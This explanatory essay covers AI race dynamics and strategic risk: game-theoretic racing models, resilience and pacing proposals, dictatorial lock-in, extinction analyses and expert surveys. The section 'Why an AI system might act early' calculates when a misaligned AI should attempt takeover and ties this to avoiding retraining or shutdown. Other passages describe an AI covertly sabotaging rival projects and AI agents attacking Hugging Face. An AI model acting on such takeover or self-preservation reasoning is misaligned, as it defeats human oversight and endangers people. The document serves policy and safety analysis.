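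Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, concentrate on making attacks fail. In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond, which removes the need to launch on warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however the race to AGI goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

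The earlier example shows why this might work. Suppose the follower's preparations are good enough that AGI would shift the odds of winning a war only to 70 to 30 in the leader's favor. The leader could then get 0.6 per period by fighting later, so it might leave the follower as much as 0.4. The follower would get the same amount by fighting now, and without a war it might get much more in the meantime. The follower therefore has no reason to start a war.

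Mazarr's alternative, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", also centres on resilience. He adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence, and enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. He accepts that trust is too low to rely on promises alone. His argument depends on superintelligence coming gradually and unevenly, as he expects, and he concedes that a single clear threshold could change everything.

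Resilience and MAIM also conflict. MAIM works only if AI projects remain vulnerable, but a country needs hidden, dispersed and well-protected data centres to withstand an attack. Such data centres would let the country race with less fear of sabotage, and a rival might not be able to tell whether the country was preparing to defend itself or to dominate. Preparations such as backup systems for hospitals and power grids cause less of this problem, because they reduce the harm from an attack without protecting the AI project.

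### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the race to AGI has this structure.

Two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by putting less effort into safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which represents dangers such as loss of control, new weapons and war. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

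(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is a country's gain from accelerating alone, before subtracting the cost c. If c is larger than this gain, the race becomes a coordination game, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, which are invented numbers. The left side is then 2.

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
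| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for that country, 3 for the other | 5 for that country, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

If c = 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 5 instead of 6. If c = 3, neither has a reason to accelerate first, but each would accelerate if it expected the other to. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Verification therefore matters most when both countries would like to cooperate. *The Manhattan Trap* calls the second case a trust dilemma and argues that the race to superintelligence is already one, because the assumptions that imply winning is valuable also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

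Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint then depends partly on the profits from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the c = 1 case, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint can last if going slowly together earns each country at least about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance rises to 50%, the difference has to be at least 1. So an agreement that holds while AGI seems distant could break down as it gets close. In practice, better models also bring in money immediately, so these interim profits may favour acceleration too.

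The model assumes that both countries agree about the risks and that a second racer adds no danger. The second assumption may make racing look better than it is. If c were 3 when one country raced but more than 5 when both did, each country would do best to hold back even if its rival raced.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly concludes that a mutual moratorium on developing superintelligence can be in both states' interest if losing control would do enough harm. It argues that recent evidence is raising governments' estimates of that harm. It also discusses an objection from the American Enterprise Institute that the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after a public call for such a moratorium. But one company's plan doesn't show what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered to stop as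 well.

### Three outcomes of an unchecked race

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a study published in December 2025, asks what would happen if AI research became highly automated and no international agreement restrained it. It predicts that superpowers would race to superintelligence, with one of three outcomes:

- One superpower gains permanent dominance over everyone else.
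- A superpower that is falling behind attacks to stop the leader, starting a war between major powers.
- Someone loses control of a powerful AI, leading to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

According to the study, the follower will probably attack if AI progress is predictable or if the leader fails to hide its progress, because the follower can then see that it is about to lose. Sarah Kreps, in the volume that bears her name, argues instead that faster and more transparent progress could make the world safer by ending a long period in which states have to guess at each other's abilities.

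Disagreements about who is ahead and commitment problems are different causes of war. Transparency can settle such a disagreement, but it can't solve a commitment problem, and it makes matters worse if it shows the follower that its last chance to stop the leader is approaching. Transparency would help most if it showed that nobody was close to a decisive lead.

Countries that can't compete in such a race would be in a weak position. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI project by withholding parts of the chip supply chain, but the study predicts that superpowers would replace these suppliers within a few years. A smaller nuclear power could threaten to use its weapons, but it would be hard to specify exactly when it would use them, and the threat leaves no room for a smaller response. The remaining option is to ally with one superpower and hope it wins, which the study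 calls the "Vassal's Wager". This works out well only if the superpower finishes first, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war, and then still respects its partner's independence. If each of these had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%.

The three outcomes follow from the study's assumption that access to the best AI overwhelmingly determines power once research is automated. If followers can copy the leader quickly, or if nuclear deterrence survives, the race might leave several countries with very powerful AI and none with a DSA. The study considers a plateau in AI progress, but not rapid progress in which nobody pulls far ahead.

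### Why an AI system might act early

An AI system that wanted power could face the same pressure as a declining state. If it had rivals, it might act early even if its odds of success were poor, as Sotala's argument about timing implies.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over today, and the chance rises by 5 percentage points a month. With no rivals, it should wait until success is nearly certain. But if there is a 10% chance each month that a rival acts first, it should wait only until its own chance of success reaches 45%. If the monthly risk is 30%, it should wait only one month and then act with a 15% chance of success. More competition between AI systems could therefore lead to more takeover attempts and more failures.

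An AI's rival could be its own successor. Developers replace their models every few months, so an AI with goals its developers didn't intend might have little time to act before they retrained it or shut it down. People could offer it a deal, such as preserving it if it cooperated. But it couldn't go to court if they broke the deal, and they would have little reason to trust its promises either.

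This argument applies only to an AI that has long-term goals, understands its situation and cares more about succeeding than about obeying. An AI that preferred to do nothing when in doubt would not be tempted to act, even if it had little time left. But if the argument is right, poor chances of success may not stop an AI from trying, so developers shouldn't take comfort from them.

### Racing or pacing

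Rendall and colleagues report that President Donald Trump has summed up the case for racing as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. If China will race whatever the United States does, holding back would let an authoritarian government build AGI first. In the c = 1 case of RAND's model, a country that holds back while its rival accelerates gets a payoff of 3 instead of 5. Kreps's argument also favours speed.

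Miles Brundage, another contributor to the same volume, replies that speed itself is dangerous, because fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American effort to get there first could push China into racing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it plays a growing role in building the next generation of AI. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models showed how badly a group of AI agents could behave. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could take over computers across the whole internet.

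His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators ongoing access to their work, similar to an employee's, which Anthropic has promised to do regardless. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with their governments' support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

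Bauschard notes that, according to the essay, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If that lead is seven months, the United States could delay reaching any given level of AI by at most seven months without falling behind. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels, so a slowdown by democracies alone would be too short. They would need a longer lead, perhaps through stricter limits on chip exports, or an agreement with China. Chinese progress might also slow if there were fewer American advances to copy, but nobody knows by how much.

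The commitment problem makes it risky for the United States to extend its lead. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort. He writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. He agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But using the lead to slow down would make an American monopoly less likely and so give China less reason to attack, provided that China could see the slowdown.

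Other critics object to who would be in charge of a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's competitors, responded favourably. Anthropic's commercial interest in a slowdown is a good reason to have governments write the rules, but we can't judge from it whether slowing down is wise.

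Amodei has since moved towards legislation. His principles for new laws, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, and a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

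The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is a small step toward this. Reuters reported in December that six American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for their internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Outside auditors could make it harder for one company to cut corners without the others finding out. That might ease the race among American companies, especially if the auditors get the kind of access Amodei wants.

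These measures do not limit how fast the companies develop AI, and the government can't punish a company for breaking a voluntary commitment. They also do little to reduce the danger of war. China has promised nothing in return, and auditors who report to American companies or officials would not reassure a Chinese government that feared an American monopoly. To be reassured, China would need some way to check American AI projects for itself, and the United States would want to be able to check Chinese projects too.

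## What harm could follow once someone has the advantage?

An actor that gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) or a major strategic advantage (MSA) might not use it. After Japan surrendered, the United States attacked nobody with nuclear weapons while it still had a monopoly on them. Whether a future holder of a DSA or MSA showed the same restraint would depend on what it wanted, what it feared, and whether anybody could still stop it.

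### Why a holder might do harm

Some holders might be cruel. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that people who seek power and become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. This worry applies more to an individual or small group that plotted its way to power than to a state that can still replace its leaders.

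Even someone who wasn't cruel might use the advantage to do harm out of fear. Rapid AI progress would keep producing new weapons and persuasive ideologies, any of which could lead to the overthrow of whoever was in charge. The holder might also expect rivals to catch up within months and decide to cripple them first. Martin warns that advanced AI could lead to weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, which would make any war that followed worse.

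Other rulers might be indifferent to people they no longer needed, a danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But a ruler with an AI workforce would save very little by neglecting everyone. If output had grown a hundredfold, giving everyone today's average income would cost 1% of it. A human ruler would refuse only if they cared very little about other people. An AI system with no concern for people might refuse because it could use even that 1% for something else.

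Finally, an AI might have goals that its developers never intended. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the two ideas behind this concern. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off and acquiring resources. In one thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible kills people because they might switch it off and because it can use their atoms. In another, credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an AI takes over the Earth's resources to build computers that can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

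### How a dictatorship could become permanent

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman analysed this possibility in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They define a feature of society, such as a ruler, a set of institutions or a set of values, as locked in when its long-run future goes from quite uncertain to much less so. The feature can still change, as long as few possibilities remain.

Forethought summarises how a dominant power could use AGI to keep its rules in force. The power would write a constitution, as long and subtle as it likes, and train an AGI to enforce it. This AGI would have authority over the police and the army, which would also consist of AI systems and robots. The power would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. It would periodically reload the original to check whether the working systems had drifted. This would be like the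 American Supreme Court being able to bring back the constitution's drafters and ask what they had meant.

Past regimes have ended for reasons that this arrangement, together with other technologies, might remove:

| What has ended past regimes | How AI could prevent it | What could still end the regime |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | The ruler lives on through better medicine or as a digital copy | The ruler changes their mind or gives up power |
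| Soldiers and officials defect | Loyal AI systems do their jobs | The systems share a flaw and fail together |
| The people revolt | Robots and surveillance stop them, or the regime creates citizens who approve of it | A revolt succeeds while the regime still needs human workers |
| Leaders make mistakes, or inventions upset the old order | AI predicts problems, and eventually little remains to invent | Something happens that no AI foresaw |
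| Foreign rivals interfere | The regime rules everyone, or has defences that nobody can break | A rival survives with its own AI or nuclear weapons |

Forethought imagines Stalin training AI systems to imitate his personality and using them to fill the Politburo, the police and the army. A later regime might not need to be repressive if most of its citizens were AI systems designed to admire the ruler, because it would have little reason to spy on them.

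A regime wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. It might begin with enough control to be fairly sure of ten years in power, use those years to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty more. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A regime with a 10% chance of collapsing in each such period has about a 35% chance of surviving ten of them. If every period lasts ten years, that is a century. If the first lasts ten years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, it is more than 10,000 years. If the risk also halves from one period to the next, the regime has about an 81% chance of never collapsing. The early periods are therefore the best time to resist, and whether the regime lasts may already be mostly decided by the time anyone can see that it is permanent.

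Lock-in can happen without a dictator. Two countries could agree to a treaty that AI enforces in both, or a majority could design future generations to share its moral views. People could even make their own beliefs permanent. Forethought's example is a religious zealot who modifies their mind so that no evidence can ever change it.

The argument that all this is technically possible is fairly good, because computers can already copy and check information almost perfectly. It is harder to know whether the enforcers would work as intended. An AGI that misunderstood the constitution would preserve the misunderstanding just as accurately, and checking it against the original wouldn't help. A group of rulers could also fall out before they agreed on what to lock in.

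In the 2021 Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his argument that this may be the most important century in history, and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who published a fuller analysis with Finnveden and Shulman the next year. That analysis fills much of the technical gap, but it doesn't establish whether a future ruler would want to keep power forever. Forethought thinks many would, since people have so often tried to entrench their power or ideology. In the thirteenth century, for instance, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people and helped wipe out their religion.

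### Extinction and disempowerment

If a misaligned AI system had a decisive strategic advantage, people might survive but lose control of their future. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes AI gaining power from people losing it, and examines what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. For example, an AI could run every power station in a country while people could still replace it.

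Sotala describes a scenario in which Google starts to follow the advice of a strategic AI and becomes richer and more influential. The AI also writes code that is too complicated for people to understand, and some of it quietly sabotages other AI projects. Google ends up dominating the world, but the AI is really in charge.

Killing everyone would be much harder than taking control, according to a 2025 RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the findings in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team studied whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, not whether it would want to.

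An AI probably could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, because people are too numerous and too spread out for the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994%. The team thought a combination of diseases could be nearly 100% lethal, but the AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

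Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but some greenhouse gases are far more powerful than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer concludes that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to, controlled the necessary physical systems, could hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and could keep operating without people. He thinks somebody could build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally.

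Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control would not need to hurry, since it would have billions of years to cause human extinction. It could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in many genocides.

RAND's analysis is more reassuring about an AI with a major strategic advantage than about one with a decisive advantage. An AI that could strike only once would probably leave survivors who could fight back. An AI that already ruled the world would control the physical systems and have nothing to hide, so it would have overcome most of the obstacles to causing human extinction. Vermeer says that none of his extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but such an AI could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of covering it with factories.

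### When one disaster leads to another

The simplest harm from a major strategic advantage is a single attack, such as the release of an engineered disease, that kills ten million people or more. Sotala argues that such a disaster could also cause what Bostrom and colleagues call "global turbulence", in which existing institutions are under challenge and coordination and long-term planning become harder. If a second AI project then got out of control, it could do more damage than it otherwise would have.

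Suppose governments normally stop 90% of dangerous AI projects before they do serious harm. If there are five such projects, the chance that at least one gets through is about 41%. If a disaster weakens governments so that they stop only 60%, the chance rises to about 92%.

A disaster might instead make governments more careful. Bales (2025) acknowledges in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that a dramatic accident could lead to better regulation. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of the government is still working afterwards. Fear may make officials more careful, but probably not if the disaster has killed many of them or used up every hospital bed and emergency budget.

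### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe happens abruptly, typically because of one superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society over years, until it collapses after an event that a healthier society would have survived.

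Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, and fake videos have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Hackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

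Civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread fast, but weak evidence that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. Her scenario also needs many things to go wrong together. It is more convincing as a path to tens of millions of deaths than as a path to extinction.

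The accumulative view does change who might have an MSA, because each smaller harm weakens defences and so reduces the ability the next attacker needs, even if nobody's AI improves. The hackers in Kasirzadeh's example might have caused only brief disruption in a society with spare transformers, trusted news and a working government.

Bales's model is similar, but he explains in more detail how the harms would make one another worse. He starts from a world in which no actor is dominant, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has unlimited ambitions. Even there, he argues, AI could undermine society's ability to respond:

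- Inequality and unemployment could turn people against the state.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust public services, as COVID-19 nearly did in Britain.
- Rich people could protect themselves and lose interest in solving the problem.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem was.

Bales suggests three ways this could end in an existential catastrophe. Power could become concentrated in a few hands, people could gradually hand control of society to AI systems, or an AI could seize it. A takeover that would fail today might succeed in a society already in crisis, so a DSA could result from the disorder as well as cause harm. Bales doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and he sets aside ways in which AI might help.

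Kasirzadeh recommends central, international control of the most advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe, and many separate bodies that watch for growing weaknesses to prevent an accumulative one. A society could do both, although a powerful central authority might itself become dangerous.

### Could a restrained holder make the world safer?

A world of independent states has dangers of its own. If a war that kills hundreds of millions of people has a 0.5% chance of starting each year, the chance of at least one such war within a century is about 39%. An actor with a DSA could forbid these wars, shut down reckless AI projects and stop anyone from making a pandemic, while otherwise leaving people alone. It could also enforce states' promises to each other, which would solve the commitment problem that might lead them to attack early. Forethought notes that such an actor might think it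 irresponsible to give up power, since a fascist regime could follow.

This requires the holder to have good aims. A group of democracies might have them, but whoever took the most risks or was most willing to deceive could just as well win the race. Nobody can choose the winner in advance, so the case for a good holder doesn't justify racing to become one.

The holder would also have to remain good when nobody could correct it. Forethought points out that moral progress often depends on open debate, and a dictator would never have to hear an opposing view. Even sincere people can be badly wrong. Forethought observes that the American founders' values have lasted about 250 years in a modified form, but some of the modifications were essential. The constitution they wrote protected slavery, and an AGI that had enforced their original intentions might still be protecting it.

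Finally, the holder's AI would have to stay under control. Preventing every secret weapons project would probably require giving AI systems access to almost every laboratory and computer in the world. If those systems were misaligned, the holder would already have given them most of the access they needed to take over. Methods for checking AI systems' goals are still unreliable, so this requirement may be the weakest part of the case today.

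Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) rejects a future in which an AI or a small unelected group controls humanity, even if people live comfortably. It accepts some restrictions on AI but argues that they should address specific, measurable risks.

A treaty would be less dangerous than a benevolent world ruler. For example, countries could let AI systems enforce a ban on biological weapons and unauthorised superintelligence, and the ban would expire unless the countries renewed it. The treaty would prevent fewer wars than the ruler could, but people could correct their mistakes.

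### What experts estimate

The most useful surveys of these outcomes are a few years old. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) about risks up to 2100.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
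|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
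| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |

The two medians from 2023 can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different researchers answered the two questions, and the wording evidently affected their answers. Both questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, so we can't tell how many respondents expected people to survive.

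In the 2022 survey, both groups thought a catastrophe that left survivors was at least four times as likely as extinction. That fits RAND's conclusion that killing everyone is hard. The survey's threshold for a catastrophe, 10% of humanity, is about 800 million people, far above Sotala's ten million, so both groups would presumably have given higher probabilities under his definition.

Some specialists are much more pessimistic. One of Kulveit's co-authors, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, thinks complete disempowerment and extinction could be "more likely than not". Vermeer's team doubted that such forecasts would help policymakers much, so it looked at methods of killing instead.

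Neither survey included a question about how likely it is that people would use AI to set up a permanent dictatorship. Forethought's essay comes closest to such an estimate, with a rough personal judgement that about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be will disappear this century. It attributes most of that to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover, such as one country or group coming to dominate the rest.
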